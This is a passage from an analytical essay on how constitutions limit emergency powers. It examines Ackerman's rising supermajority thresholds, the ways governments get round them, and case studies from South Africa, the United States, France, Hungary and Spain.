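| DA | 0 | 62 |
| Freedom Front Plus | 0 | 7 |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 0 | 5 |
| African Christian Democratic Party | 0 | 4 |

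Only 260 of the 400 members voted. The 182 who defeated the Bill would have been too few to pass even a first extension under its terms, though the ANC would no doubt have brought in more of its members if needed. The EFF's 25 votes against the Bill are more significant, because they were more than twice the ten extra votes the ANC would have needed to extend a state of emergency after July 2020. The government might therefore have been able to extend one with the support of a single opposition party. But the vote took place two months after the restrictions had ended, and the EFF might have been less willing to vote for another three months of restrictions than to oppose the Bill.

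After the 2024 election, the DA, the Inkatha Freedom Party and the Freedom Front Plus, which had all voted for the Bill, joined the ANC in government. Velenkosini Hlabisa of the Inkatha Freedom Party became the minister with the power to extend a state of disaster. The DA nevertheless continued its case, and in February 2025 its lawyers argued before the Constitutional Court against a government that included DA ministers.

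Reform of the Act has since focused on practical matters. Shortly before the 2024 election, officials told the committee on local government that they planned to overhaul the disaster system and its legislation. The Parliament of South Africa's account covers early warnings, risk data and the speed of rescue services, but not who should approve extensions. In 2026 Hlabisa called the legal framework solid but warned that legislation was not enough by itself, SAnews reported in *Indaba places effective disaster management under the spotlight*.

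Bodasing disagrees about the framework and recommends stronger parliamentary oversight and automatic expiry dates for disaster regulations. She links weak oversight to corruption. The Special Investigating Unit, a state anti-corruption body, examined 5,515 contracts from the COVID-19 period and found irregularities in 2,965 of them, worth 8.9 billion rand. The contracts it examined had already aroused suspicion, so the proportion is weak evidence about government spending as a whole. Regular votes on extension would at least have given the opposition a reason to ask about the contracts while the money was still being spent.

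An expiry date alone would change little, because the Disaster Management Act has set one for states of disaster since 2002. A state of disaster lapses after three months unless the minister who declared it extends it.

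## How can a government avoid the rule, and can drafting prevent it?

South Africa's government avoided the votes that section 37 requires by relying on a different law. A government can also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one, write the emergency powers into permanent law, change the voting rule, or continue the emergency after losing a vote. Good drafting can prevent most repeated declarations, because a court only has to count days. It is much less effective against permanent laws, because a legislature that has just refused to renew an emergency can still pass laws.

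### Using a different law

A president who can detain suspects under existing laws has little reason to declare an emergency that will soon need 80 per cent support, as Cole argued in *The Priority of Morality* (2004). He pointed to two stricter American procedures that officials had left unused.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration insisted it needed a new power to detain foreign terrorism suspects. Congress granted it in section 412 of the USA PATRIOT Act, but required the government to charge or release each person within seven days and allowed federal courts to review the detention. More than two years later, the Attorney General had never used section 412. He had instead detained over 5,000 foreign nationals under older immigration and criminal laws, many of them without charge for much longer than seven days. The government held others as "material witnesses",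 under a law meant for people who might not turn up to testify. By November 2002 The Washington Post had identified 44 of these witnesses, almost half of whom had never testified.

The other procedure dated from 1996, when Congress created a special court, with a federal judge and several safeguards, to deport suspected terrorists on secret evidence. When Cole wrote, the government had never brought a case there. It had kept using secret evidence in ordinary immigration hearings, where the safeguards did not apply.

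Ackerman's answer was to include a separate section in his framework statute repealing older laws that conflict with the new regime. At a minimum, this section would have to give the new regime operational primacy by leaving the president's other powers, taken together, significantly weaker than the emergency ones. He also proposed a more demanding test, the "reappraisal criterion": whether the new regime removes the reason for an older law. For example, Congress had to review parts of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2005 and could have moved some of the Act's permanent powers into the emergency regime, so that officials could use them only after a major attack. If another attack had just happened, he would have put off the whole exercise until people were calmer.

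Operational primacy is too loose a test if drafters apply it only to a government's powers as a whole. A government that wants to detain people needs just one law that allows it, however weak its other powers are. The 5,000 detentions relied on a handful of immigration and criminal provisions that nobody would have called a rival emergency regime. Drafters therefore have to consider each power separately.

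Drafters also have to state expressly which laws the new one overrides. Ackerman predicted that with his statute in force, any court would reject the president's claim to hold Jose Padilla as an enemy combatant. Cole disagreed, because the government relied partly on Congress's authorisation of military force against al-Qaeda, and a law about peacetime emergencies would not cancel wartime powers unless it did so expressly. The Supreme Court soon gave Cole some support when it held in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (June 2004) that the same authorisation allowed the military to detain an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, though he was entitled to contest the facts. The Court dismissed Padilla's case because his lawyers had filed it in the wrong court.

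The best countermeasure is probably a clause that reserves named powers, such as detention without charge or confinement of the general population, for the emergency regime, regardless of any other law. Deciding which powers to leave out is difficult. It would be absurd to call a national vote each time officials need to evacuate a valley below a cracked dam or quarantine the passengers of one ship. But a minister can lock down a country under a disaster law, as South Africa's did, if the clause reserves too little, and 41 members of a 100-member legislature could stop flood relief if it reserves too much.

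A workable compromise would let ministers use severe powers under ordinary law for a short time in a limited area, and require an emergency vote once they exceed either limit. If the limits were 30 days and a tenth of the population, a government could still impose 29-day curfews on one district after another, so the law would have to add them together. It would also need to treat measures with the same effect as one measure, even if the minister issues them under different names.

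### Letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one

Suppose a governing party has 65 dependable votes in a legislature of 100 and follows Ackerman's timetable after an attack on 1 March. It wins the first approval on 8 March and the first renewal on 8 May. The next renewal, on 8 July, requires 70 votes, so the government knows it will lose and never calls the vote.

The table compares what happens next with and without the de-escalation rule, under which the majority needed for a new emergency starts high and falls every two months. We assume the rule also removes the executive's power to act alone until the threshold returns to a simple majority.

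| Date | Without the de-escalation rule | With the de-escalation rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | The emergency lapses | The emergency lapses |
| 9 July | The government declares a new one alone, for a week | A new one needs 70 votes, so ordinary law applies |
| 16 July | First approval needs 51 votes and passes | Ordinary law applies |
| 8 September | The emergency continues | A new one needs 60 votes and passes |
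| 16 September | First renewal needs 60 votes and passes | The emergency continues |
| 8 November | The emergency continues | Renewal needs 70 votes, so the emergency lapses |
| 16 November | The emergency lapses, and the government declares another the next day | Ordinary law applies |

Without the rule, a government with 65 votes can keep its powers indefinitely by letting ordinary law return for a few hours every four months. The rule requires two months of ordinary law before the government can try again.

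The outcome depends heavily on the rule's wording. If the threshold for a new emergency starts at the last majority the government needed, it is 60 votes, and the government can redeclare on 9 July after all. In the table, the threshold instead starts at the majority the next renewal would have needed, and the new emergency continues up the old schedule, so its first renewal needs 70 votes. If the schedule restarted, that renewal would need only 60, and the emergency would last until 8 January.

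Even under the strict version, a government with 65 votes can alternate between two months of emergency and two months of ordinary law. Under the looser version, it can have four months of emergency for every two of ordinary law. A tighter rule would base the threshold on the total number of days the country had spent under emergency powers in the previous two years, regardless of how many declarations there were.

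The United States has the same gap in its National Emergencies Act. Ackerman noted that even if Congress ended an emergency over the president's veto, the president could proclaim another under the same law or a different one. Trinidad and Tobago's government waited only a month before declaring its second emergency, and Egypt's president kept his emergency in force for years by issuing new declarations.

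If the law does not count days, a court has to decide whether an emergency is new. Ackerman's requirement of an actual attack helps, because a government that redeclared on 9 July would have to point to an attack after 1 March. But a smaller bombing by the same group in June would be both a new event and part of the old threat. Violent crime and epidemics are even harder to classify because they rise and fall without a clear beginning. Judges sometimes intervene, as Jamaica's did against repeated 14-day proclamations, but those proclamations followed one another so closely that their purpose was obvious.

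South Africa bars the state from detaining a released person again on the same grounds unless it shows a court good cause. A similar clause for declarations of emergency could help judges by requiring the government to prove that a new emergency had a different cause from the last one, instead of requiring its opponents to prove that the cause was the same.

The two methods work best together. The count of days would apply automatically, and a government facing an unrelated disaster could ask a court to restore the simple majority.

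### Writing the powers into permanent law

France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017. Two days earlier, President Emmanuel Macron had signed a counter-terrorism law that put versions of the emergency's main powers into ordinary law. The government presented the law as the way to end the emergency safely.

The new powers were narrower than the old ones. During the emergency, officials could order a search of someone's home without asking a judge, but under the 2017 law a judge in Paris had to authorise it. The interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day during the emergency. Under the new law he could forbid them to leave their town and make them report to the police once a day, for a year at most. The law also let officials close places of worship that encouraged terrorism, for up to six months, and set up security zones around places at risk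 of attack. Parliament set all four powers to expire at the end of 2020, later extended them to July 2021, and made them permanent that month.

French governments had renewed the emergency by simple majority, so the government was not avoiding a rising threshold. The law can also fairly be seen as an example of the narrow, permanent powers that Tribe and Gudridge preferred. Even so, measures that France introduced for one crisis became a lasting part of its law.

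A rising threshold would make it more tempting to pass emergency powers as permanent law. On 8 July, the government with 65 votes cannot get two more months of emergency powers, but it can pass a permanent version of them with 51. Trinidad and Tobago's government did much the same with its Special Operations Bill. Ackerman listed among the risks of his proposal that Congress would pass "supplementary" laws to get round the rising majority, but he suggested no specific remedy.

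One remedy is to make laws passed during an emergency expire when it ends. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) recommends this, and would require parliament to debate such a law again and pass it through the normal stages to keep it. France's law would then have lapsed on 1 November 2017, the day the government needed it. This would have allowed time for a calmer debate but might not have changed the result, since parliament made the powers permanent more than three years after the emergency had ended.

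Constitutional rights offer stronger protection. If a constitution allows the government to depart from certain rights only in a declared emergency, an ordinary law that copies the emergency powers must still pass the normal test in court. A legislature could make searches or curfews permanent in a form that passes the test, but not detention without trial. The protection depends on how strictly courts apply the test, and South Africa's lockdown largely passed it.

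### Changing the rule

If the escalator is in an ordinary statute, 51 senators can vote to repeal it. Ackerman imagined a future Senate in which 75 members vote to renew an emergency when the law requires 80, and the angry majority then tries to abolish the requirement. He thought that some senators who would vote for another two months of emergency would hesitate to destroy the law, and that each failed attempt at repeal would make it stronger. He may be right, but the same 75 senators would be voting in the same frightened atmosphere, and repeal could pass even if 24 of them opposed it.

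Putting the rule in a constitution gives more protection, but only if amending the constitution is harder than renewing an emergency. South Africa meets this condition, because extending an emergency takes 60 per cent of the Assembly, while amending section 37 takes two-thirds of the Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. A country that adopted Ackerman's 80 per cent step but allowed amendments by two-thirds would not meet it. A government with 70 votes out of 100 could not renew the emergency, but it could remove the 80 per cent requirement. Kenya's top step is three-quarters, and amendments need only two-thirds of parliament, but changing the emergency clause also takes a referendum.

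Some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. Ackerman cites those of Romania and Poland. Poland's also bars changes to its election laws and to the law on emergency measures. He would stop emergency authorities from changing any of the basic laws that organise the legislature, the courts and the executive.

These bans leave a gap because they end with the emergency. In the example above, both lapse on 8 July, so the government could amend the rule on 9 July and declare a new emergency that afternoon. The ban should therefore last at least until the threshold for a new emergency has fallen back to a simple majority. A safer rule would let changes to the escalator take effect only after the next election, so that the politicians who voted for them could not count on benefiting. None of these rules restrains a party with enough seats to amend everything, as Hungary's governing party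 had when it rewrote the constitution's emergency provisions in 2020 and 2022.

### Ignoring a lost vote

Ackerman expected judges to stop a president who continued an emergency without the necessary votes. He was confident that the Supreme Court would enforce a framework statute that Congress had carefully negotiated. Cole replied that American courts had consistently refused to enforce the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that requires a president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it.

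The comparison is worrying but not exact. In one of the cases Cole cites, members of Congress sued over military advisers in El Salvador, and the judge declined to decide whether the advisers were involved in hostilities. A prisoner who asks for release after a failed renewal raises a much simpler question, because the judge only has to count votes. A good law would give anyone affected by the emergency powers the right to bring such a case and require the courts to hear it within days.

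The advantage disappears if people can dispute the count, as they did in Ethiopia in 2018. The law should specify whether the percentage refers to all members, and require parliament to vote by name and publish the record the same day. It should also make the powers lapse automatically at a stated hour, so officials do not have to wait for an announcement the government may never make.

Legislative control over spending can also help. Ackerman notes that Roman dictators depended on the Senate for funds, and a modern legislature could make spending on emergency measures unlawful once the emergency ends. But the police and the army have ordinary budgets, so a determined government could keep enforcing the measures for some time without new funds.

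Ackerman argues that officials must be kept within the law throughout the emergency, partly because those who abuse detainees gain a reason to prolong it. Security officers who have tortured prisoners will fear what happens when the victims go free, so they will lobby to extend the emergency, and some may become desperate enough to support a coup. To prevent this abuse, he would give detainees regular visits from a lawyer. Fewer officers would then have a reason to help a president who refuses to give up his powers. But the wording of the rule cannot stop a president if the army and the police side with him anyway.

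### Does a stricter rule lead to more avoidance?

Ackerman gave a reason to expect governments to avoid the rule. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60, after which the emergency must end regardless of conditions in the country. Ackerman called this gap between law and reality "an invitation to lawlessness". Cole applied the same argument to Ackerman's own scheme, under which 21 per cent of a legislature could end an emergency even if the other 79 per cent believed the danger continued. Officials who share the majority's view will look for another way to act.

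Other safeguards can also give governments a reason not to declare an emergency. Poland forbids elections during an emergency and for 90 days afterwards, to stop governments from exploiting the emergency at the polls. In the spring of 2020, declaring an emergency for COVID-19 would have delayed the presidential election due that May. The government refused the opposition's calls to declare one and relied instead on an ordinary law on infectious diseases.

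The pandemic allows a broader comparison, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. They tested whether two features of a country's constitution predicted whether its government declared one. The first was how easily the government could do so, based on who declares an emergency, who must approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. The second was how much power the government would gain, such as being able to dissolve parliament or censor the press.

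The power to be gained was a strong predictor, but the ease of declaring an emergency was not. In an earlier study, however, the same economists had found that governments declare emergencies more often where it is easier. Among democracies alone, the estimate was in the expected direction but too uncertain to rule out chance.

They also examined whether governments that could already make law by decree were less likely to declare an emergency. The table shows the share of governments that declared one, with countries split at the median on each measure.

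| Power to rule by decree | Power gained in an emergency | Democracies that declared | Autocracies that declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 79% | 18% |
| Low | High | 79% | 57% |
| High | Low | 41% | 45% |
| High | High | 60% | 20% |

Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that governments treat decrees as a substitute for declaring emergencies. The democracies fit this well, since those with strong decree powers declared emergencies less often in both pairs of rows. Autocracies with strong decree powers declared them less often only where an emergency would have brought large gains, and more often where the gains were small. The figures are simple shares, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the pattern.

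Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees and India's government imposed a national lockdown by executive order, both without declaring an emergency. But people in both countries remembered how earlier governments had abused emergency powers, so their leaders may have avoided the term "state of emergency" as much as the procedure. Other countries had no suitable type of emergency to declare. WFD, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, notes that Japan's constitution has no emergency clause and that Ireland's covers only war and armed rebellion. Belgium's constitution has no emergency clause either, so Belgium gave its federal government special powers instead, according to the *Observatory on emergency situations*, a collection of countries' answers to the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional matters. In the European constitutions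 that Horváth examined, most emergency regimes concern war, internal threats to the constitutional order or natural disasters.

None of this research measures the effect of an escalator. The index of difficulty covers the first declaration, not the majorities needed for renewal, and the countries with rising thresholds are too few for a statistical test. Even with more cases, cause would be hard to establish, because countries often adopt strict rules after an earlier government abused its powers, and the memory of that abuse may also deter later governments from declaring an emergency. South Africa, for example, has both an escalator and a memory of such abuse.

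Another limitation is that Bjørnskov and Voigt studied the first wave of the pandemic, whereas a rising threshold matters most some months into a crisis. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022), based on the intergovernmental organisation's global monitoring, found that countries changed their legal approach as the pandemic went on. A study comparing those later choices across countries with different renewal rules would come closer to an answer.

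The choice of law may also matter less than lawyers suppose. DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the oversight of armies and police forces, found no evidence that any one type of law, whether emergency laws, disaster laws or special COVID-19 laws, had provided more effective checks than the others. If that is right, a government that avoids the emergency regime does not always escape control, but it does avoid the votes that an escalator requires.

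The most useful finding for drafters is that governments declared emergencies when they had more power to gain. This supports Ackerman's emphasis on the gap between emergency and ordinary powers. A country could widen that gap by adding emergency powers, which would make emergency rule both more attractive to governments and more dangerous. Widening it by reducing ordinary powers is safer, but it requires persuading a government to give up powers it already has.

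## Does the rule work when one party already holds two-thirds of the seats?

Hungary's government ruled by decree for most of the six years from March 2020 to May 2026. For nearly all of that time Fidesz, the party of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, and its small Christian Democratic ally held about two-thirds of the 199 seats in parliament. Ackerman's schedule requires 70 per cent for the second renewal of an emergency, so Orbán would have needed opposition votes from that point on. But two-thirds of the members can amend Hungary's constitution, so his party could have removed the requirement before it needed those votes.

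### The Coronavirus Act of 2020

On 11 March 2020 the Hungarian government declared a state of danger because of COVID-19. In a state of danger, the government may issue decrees that override Acts of Parliament. The Fundamental Law, the country's 2011 constitution, allowed a state of danger after a natural disaster or an industrial accident but did not mention epidemics. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján (2025), in *From Constitutional Risk Management to Constitutional Risk Management (Emergency Law Misuse)*, therefore consider the declaration formally unconstitutional.

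Under the Fundamental Law, each emergency decree also lapsed after 15 days unless Parliament agreed to extend it, so a decree of 11 March would expire on 26 March. The government responded with a bill in which Parliament agreed in advance to extend every emergency decree, including those the government had not yet written, for as long as the state of danger lasted, and the bill had no end date.

The government needed four-fifths of the votes to expedite the bill, and the opposition refused. This delayed the bill by about a week, and on 30 March the governing parties passed it as Act XII of 2020. Four-fifths is also the top step of Ackerman's schedule, so Hungary shows that a minority with a veto at that level can do very little if the veto covers only the timetable.

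Opposition parties had offered to support the bill if it included a time limit. *Hungary's Enabling Act* (Uitz, 2020) reports that Orbán told Parliament he would not accept one as a matter of principle. He and his justice minister, Judit Varga, argued that no limit was necessary because Parliament could revoke the powers at any time.

That was legally correct, but revoking the powers would have taken a majority, and the opposition had only about a third of the seats. A time limit would have forced the governing parties to hold renewal votes and defend the decrees each time, though they could have won every vote without the opposition.

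Uitz asks why Orbán wanted such an Act when he could rely on two-thirds of Parliament. She concludes that it let the government do as it pleased while keeping the appearance of a working democracy, with Parliament and the Constitutional Court still sitting. If she is right, Orbán thought it worth avoiding even votes he was certain to win, which supports Ackerman's view that renewal votes have some effect however members behave. Orbán himself cited the uncertain course of the epidemic. That uncertainty is a better reason for wide powers than for powers with no time limit. During the same epidemic, France used a law that allowed two months at a time, and Romania's parliament approved a 30-day emergency in an online vote.

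The Act also postponed by-elections and referendums until the state of danger ended, and it made some kinds of scaremongering a crime. The Constitutional Court upheld the new offence that summer, but ruled that it covered only people who knowingly spread false or distorted facts that hinder the response, not people who criticise the government.

### June 2020 and after

The Act was in force for about eleven weeks, from 31 March to 17 June 2020. The ban on elections had made Uitz suspect that the government expected to keep its powers for a long time, so the early end counts in the government's favour.

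But in the same month Parliament also passed a law of 410 articles that moved a number of emergency provisions into ordinary law. It also amended the health care act so that the government could declare an "epidemic alert" for six months and extend it as often as it thought necessary, without asking Parliament. An alert gives the government many of the powers of a state of danger, but doesn't let it limit rights beyond the ordinary standard. The government declared an alert when it lifted the state of danger, and kept it in force until December 2022. South Africa's Disaster Management Act works in much the same way as the amended health care act.

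Hungary's government declared a second state of danger in November 2020. Parliament passed a new enabling law, this time with an expiry date, and on the day it expired the government declared a third state of danger. Gárdos-Orosz and Burján count more than a thousand emergency decrees between 2020 and 2024, including a special tax on sightseeing buses, rules on wine production and limits on the right to strike in schools. The government gave no reason for many of them.

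Fidesz also used its two-thirds majority to rewrite the emergency chapter of the Fundamental Law. Parliament passed the Ninth Amendment in 2020, and it took effect in November 2022. It reduced the types of emergency from six to three and moved decree powers from the president and a defence council to the government. The Tenth Amendment added a new constitutional ground for declaring a state of danger, a war or humanitarian disaster in a neighbouring country. *Never-Ending Exception* (Mészáros, 2022) reports that Varga submitted it on the evening of 3 May 2022. Just over three weeks later, on 25 May, the government used the new ground to declare a state of danger because of the war in Ukraine.

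### A two-thirds requirement under a two-thirds government

The amended rules let parliament extend a state of danger for up to 180 days at a time, but only by a two-thirds majority. In October 2025 it extended the Ukraine emergency to 13 May 2026 by 127 votes to 56, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025).

The 127 votes were 69 per cent of the 183 cast but fewer than 133, which is two-thirds of all 199 members, so the threshold must depend on how many members take part. Extending what Hungary's constitution calls a state of emergency, a separate regime for violent or unlawful threats to the state, requires two-thirds of all members. Orbán's parties did not need to meet that higher threshold in October 2025, though they could presumably have found the six extra votes.

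The extension kept the state of danger in force during the April 2026 parliamentary election. András Kristóf Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, told Telex that the government could in theory use decrees to redraw constituencies or restrict assemblies, but he did not expect it to go that far. He gave milder examples from the 2022 campaign, such as a decree that lifted tax confidentiality so the prime minister could write to parents who had received refunds.

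A further change, the Fifteenth Amendment, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*, the government could now override an Act of Parliament only with Parliament's explicit permission. This required a two-thirds majority and could last at most six months, and Parliament could specify which laws it covered.

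The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) called the new safeguard "largely illusory" as long as one government held a stable two-thirds majority. On 3 February the government used a general permission from parliament to issue a decree that ended court cases over the "solidarity contribution", a payment it requires from local councils. The dispute, which involved Budapest among other councils, was about money and had nothing to do with Ukraine.

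On 6 May 2026, the Constitutional Court annulled the parts of this decree that concerned the courts, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report*. Orbán had already lost the election. In 2025, the Court had dealt with 24 cases about emergency measures without ruling on the substance of any. The timing fits Ackerman's prediction that judges would wait for a political signal before resisting emergency powers, although one ruling could have other explanations.

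### How the state of danger ended

Telex pointed out in October 2025 that the state of danger would have to end in May if no party won two-thirds of the new parliament. The two-thirds requirement had never restrained Orbán, but if the opposition had won 110 seats, it could not have extended the emergency without help from Fidesz. A flat supermajority requirement barely constrains a party that already has the votes, and it may hamper the next government more than the one that adopted it.

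The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won a two-thirds majority in the election of 12 April 2026. Magyar asked the outgoing government to extend the state of danger to 31 May to give his ministers time to change the relevant laws. Instead, the new Parliament used its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law. XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026) gives the vote as 190 to 6. According to Daily News Hungary, the measures Parliament kept included a pause on debt payments for farmers hit by frost, drought or swine fever, mostly until 30 November 2026.

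The state of danger lapsed on 13 May. According to European Pravda's *Hungary’s Magyar scraps state of emergency introduced by Orbán* (2026), Magyar wrote on Facebook that the country was "saying goodbye to rule by decree". Tisza had the votes to extend the state of danger but chose not to, so the voting rule did not cause it to lapse.

Hungary has been in a different emergency, a nationwide "crisis situation caused by mass immigration", since March 2016. In September 2026 Magyar's government extended it to 31 December, although the conditions that could justify it were absent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). The constitution's two-thirds requirement does not apply to this emergency because it is based on the asylum act, an ordinary law.

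### Ackerman's schedule in a parliament of 199

If Hungary had applied Ackerman's percentages to all members of parliament, the first approval of an emergency would have needed 100 votes, and successive renewals would have needed 120, 140 and 160. The table compares these thresholds with the smallest possible two-thirds majority, which was roughly the size of Orbán's, and with three recorded votes.

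| | Votes in favour | 60 per cent (120) | 70 per cent (140) | 80 per cent (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest two-thirds majority | 133 | +13 | −7 | −27 |
| Extension of the state of danger, October 2025 | 127 | +7 | −13 | −33 |
| Law keeping emergency decrees, May 2026 | 190 | +70 | +50 | +30 |
| Seventeenth Amendment, July 2026 | 139 | +19 | −1 | −21 |

A government with 133 seats can pass the first approval and the first renewal alone. At the second renewal it needs seven votes from the other 66 members, and at the third it needs 27.

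If Ackerman's schedule had applied from 11 March 2020, Parliament would have voted on 18 March, 18 May and 18 July. Orbán's parties could have won the first two votes unaided, and the state of danger ended in June, a month before the third vote, which would have required 140 votes in favour. Ackerman's rule would therefore have forced two public votes on this emergency and prevented Act XII from removing its end date, but it would not have given the opposition a veto.

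The rule would have had much more effect on what followed. Under the de-escalation rule, the threshold would have fallen back to a simple majority by the autumn, so the government could have declared the November 2020 emergency in the normal way. It would have needed 140 votes by mid-March 2021 and 160 by mid-May. Declaring a third state of danger on the day the second expired would not have helped, because the threshold would have carried over. From then until May 2026, the government would have had to win opposition votes about thirty times in a row.

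The opposition might well have supplied the extra votes at first. It had offered to support time-limited powers in March 2020, and an escalating requirement has a time limit built in. The government could also have won seven votes from one minor party in return for a favour. But 27 votes would have required substantial concessions, and the opposition would probably have asked the government to drop the tax on sightseeing buses and the limits on school strikes first.

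By October 2025 a bargain was unlikely. Because 56 members voted against the extension, at most 143 could have voted for it, even if every member had attended. That would have fallen short of an 80 per cent requirement, and the state of danger would have ended that day.

The May 2026 vote, by contrast, shows that even a bitterly divided legislature can reach 80 per cent when the measures are practical and both sides want an orderly end. The 190 members who voted for the law made up 95 per cent of Parliament. But they were voting to leave a state of emergency, and members may be less willing to support a government that wants to stay in one.

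All of this assumes that the law sets its thresholds as a share of all members. If it counted only votes cast, as Hungary's own rule apparently does, a government with 133 votes could pass the 70 per cent step alone whenever at least nine of its 66 opponents were missing, because 133 is 70 per cent of 190. In October 2025, when 56 members voted against, the government would have needed 131 votes in favour. A supermajority requirement that counts votes cast is weakest against a dominant party whose opponents are demoralised or boycott the chamber, as Fidesz members did in July 2026.

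### A party that can amend the constitution

Ackerman worried that the ANC, with its large majorities in South Africa, could win every renewal. In Hungary, the dominant party could also change the rule itself with the same 133 votes. The table shows how this affects the schedule.

| Government's seats | First vote at which it needs other parties | Can it amend the constitution alone? |
|---|---|---|
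| 100 to 119 | First renewal | No |
| 120 to 132 | Second renewal | No |
| 133 to 139 | Second renewal | Yes |
| 140 to 159 | Third renewal | Yes |
| 160 or more | Never | Yes |

The requirement reliably restrains only the governments in the first two rows, because those in the third and fourth can avoid it by passing an amendment.

For a government willing to amend the constitution, the real threshold for renewing an emergency is the number of votes needed to renew it or the number needed to amend the constitution, whichever is lower. The government needs help from other parties only if it holds fewer seats than that. In Hungary, the steps of 120, 140 and 160 votes would become 120, 133 and 133, and everything Ackerman added above two-thirds would disappear.

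Amending a constitution takes longer than renewing a state of emergency, and unlike a renewal, it attracts attention abroad and obliges members to vote openly for weaker safeguards. This would deter some governments, but Hungary's record suggests that a disciplined party soon learns to tolerate it. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats for a total of 14 years, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026), and it changed the emergency rules repeatedly in the last six.

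Tisza has been just as quick. In June 2026 it amended the Fundamental Law to limit prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit applies retroactively and so stops Orbán from returning, according to *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. On 13 July Tisza passed the Seventeenth Amendment, which allows the removal of the president, Tamás Sulyok, who took office under Orbán. Szabadság's *Elfogadta a magyar Országgyűlés az alaptörvény módosítását* (2026) reports that the vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz absent. That is one vote short of the 70 per cent step, so if a single Tisza member was missing that day, the party could have reached it alone. A few days earlier, Sándor's *Bojkottálták a fideszesek az Alaptörvény-módosítást, de csak késleltethetik az elkerülhetetlent* (2026) observed that Fidesz's boycott could delay the amendment but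 not stop it.

### How high would the threshold for amendment have to be?

The threshold for amending the rule would have to be at least as high as the top step for renewal. In a parliament of 199 with an 80 per cent step, an amendment would need 160 votes. A government with 159 seats would then need votes from other members to renew the emergency or abolish the requirement. With 160 seats it could do both alone, and no voting rule inside parliament would restrain it.

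Applying that threshold to the whole constitution would be a mistake. Forty members could block any amendment, and a party that had written the constitution to suit itself could protect its work long after voters had rejected it. If Fidesz had required 80 per cent for amendments in 2011, neither of Tisza's changes in the summer of 2026 would have passed. Tisza says its amendments restore checks and balances, while Fidesz calls them an unprecedented concentration of power. Whichever party is right, a rule meant to prevent permanent emergencies should not determine whether such amendments pass.

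A better design would apply the higher amendment threshold only to the emergency chapter and to the clause that sets the threshold. If that clause were not covered, a two-thirds majority could repeal it and then amend the emergency chapter.

Hungarian courts could enforce such a threshold more easily than most other limits. Under Article 24 of the Fundamental Law, in the official translation published by Nemzeti Jogszabálytár, the national law database, the Constitutional Court may review an amendment only to check whether Parliament followed the required procedure, so it could not strike one down for weakening a safeguard. But the number of votes an amendment needs is a matter of procedure, so the Court could presumably annul one that passed with 150 votes when the constitution required 160.

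Relying on the Court has a weakness, because Parliament elects the Court's 15 judges to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote of all MPs. A party that holds two-thirds of the seats for long enough chooses all the judges who would have to rule against it. Uitz points out that by 2020 every judge on the Court owed the post to the governing coalition. Ackerman hopes that judges would only have to count votes, which is some comfort, since a loyal judge would find it harder to miscount than to defer to the government about the danger.

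A rule that delays changes until after the next election would have kept Hungary's Tenth Amendment of May 2022 from taking effect until after April 2026, and the government could not have used the war in Ukraine as a ground for a state of danger. The delay would restrain a party much less if it kept winning. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats at four elections in a row, so it could have voted to repeal an escalating supermajority requirement after its first victory, and the repeal would have taken effect after its second.

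Someone must also adopt these protections. A party with two-thirds of the seats would have to give up power, and a party with fewer would need other parties' votes to pass the amendment. Adoption has the best chance when a dominant party expects to lose its position, or when several parties write a constitution together without knowing which of them will govern.

Tisza has proposed making two-thirds majorities less likely, a remedy that does not depend on thresholds. It plans to write a new constitution and then, within a year and a half to two years, a more proportional electoral law, according to Tüske (2026), in *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat*. Uitz blames Fidesz's two-thirds majority largely on a disproportionate electoral system that the party designed. Under a more proportional system, a winning party might hold 110 of the 199 seats. It would then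 need ten votes from other parties at the first renewal and 23 to amend the constitution, so Ackerman's schedule would work much as he intended.

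## Does support in parliament fall as an emergency goes on?

Parliamentary support fell sharply in Spain during the COVID-19 emergency of 2020, but hardly at all in France during the terrorism emergency of 2015 to 2017. Both countries let a simple majority extend an emergency repeatedly, so their records show how members vote when the threshold does not rise. Under Ackerman's schedule of rising thresholds, the same votes would have ended the Spanish emergency two to four weeks early. The French emergency would have ended after about three months or about six, depending on whether the law counted absent members.

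Ackerman predicts that members who back an emergency after an attack will turn against it as fear subsides. The rising threshold will not end an emergency that members keep supporting, and it may end one too soon if they withdraw their support for reasons unrelated to the danger.

Real extensions did not follow Ackerman's intervals, so the test here holds each one to the threshold that his schedule would have reached by the day it took effect. In the shorter version of the schedule, the 60 per cent threshold begins two months and a week after the declaration. Spain declared its emergency on 14 March 2020, so the 60 per cent threshold applies from 21 May. France declared its emergency on 14 November 2015, so the thresholds of 60, 70 and 80 per cent apply from 21 January, 21 March and 21 May 2016.

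### Spain loses 91 votes in two weeks

A Spanish government can declare a state of alarm for 15 days but needs the approval of the Congress of Deputies, the 350-member lower house, to extend it (El Mirón de Soria, *Aprobada la prórroga del Estado de Alerta*, 2020). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez asked for six extensions between March and June 2020. His left-wing coalition had only 155 seats, so he depended on other parties from the start.

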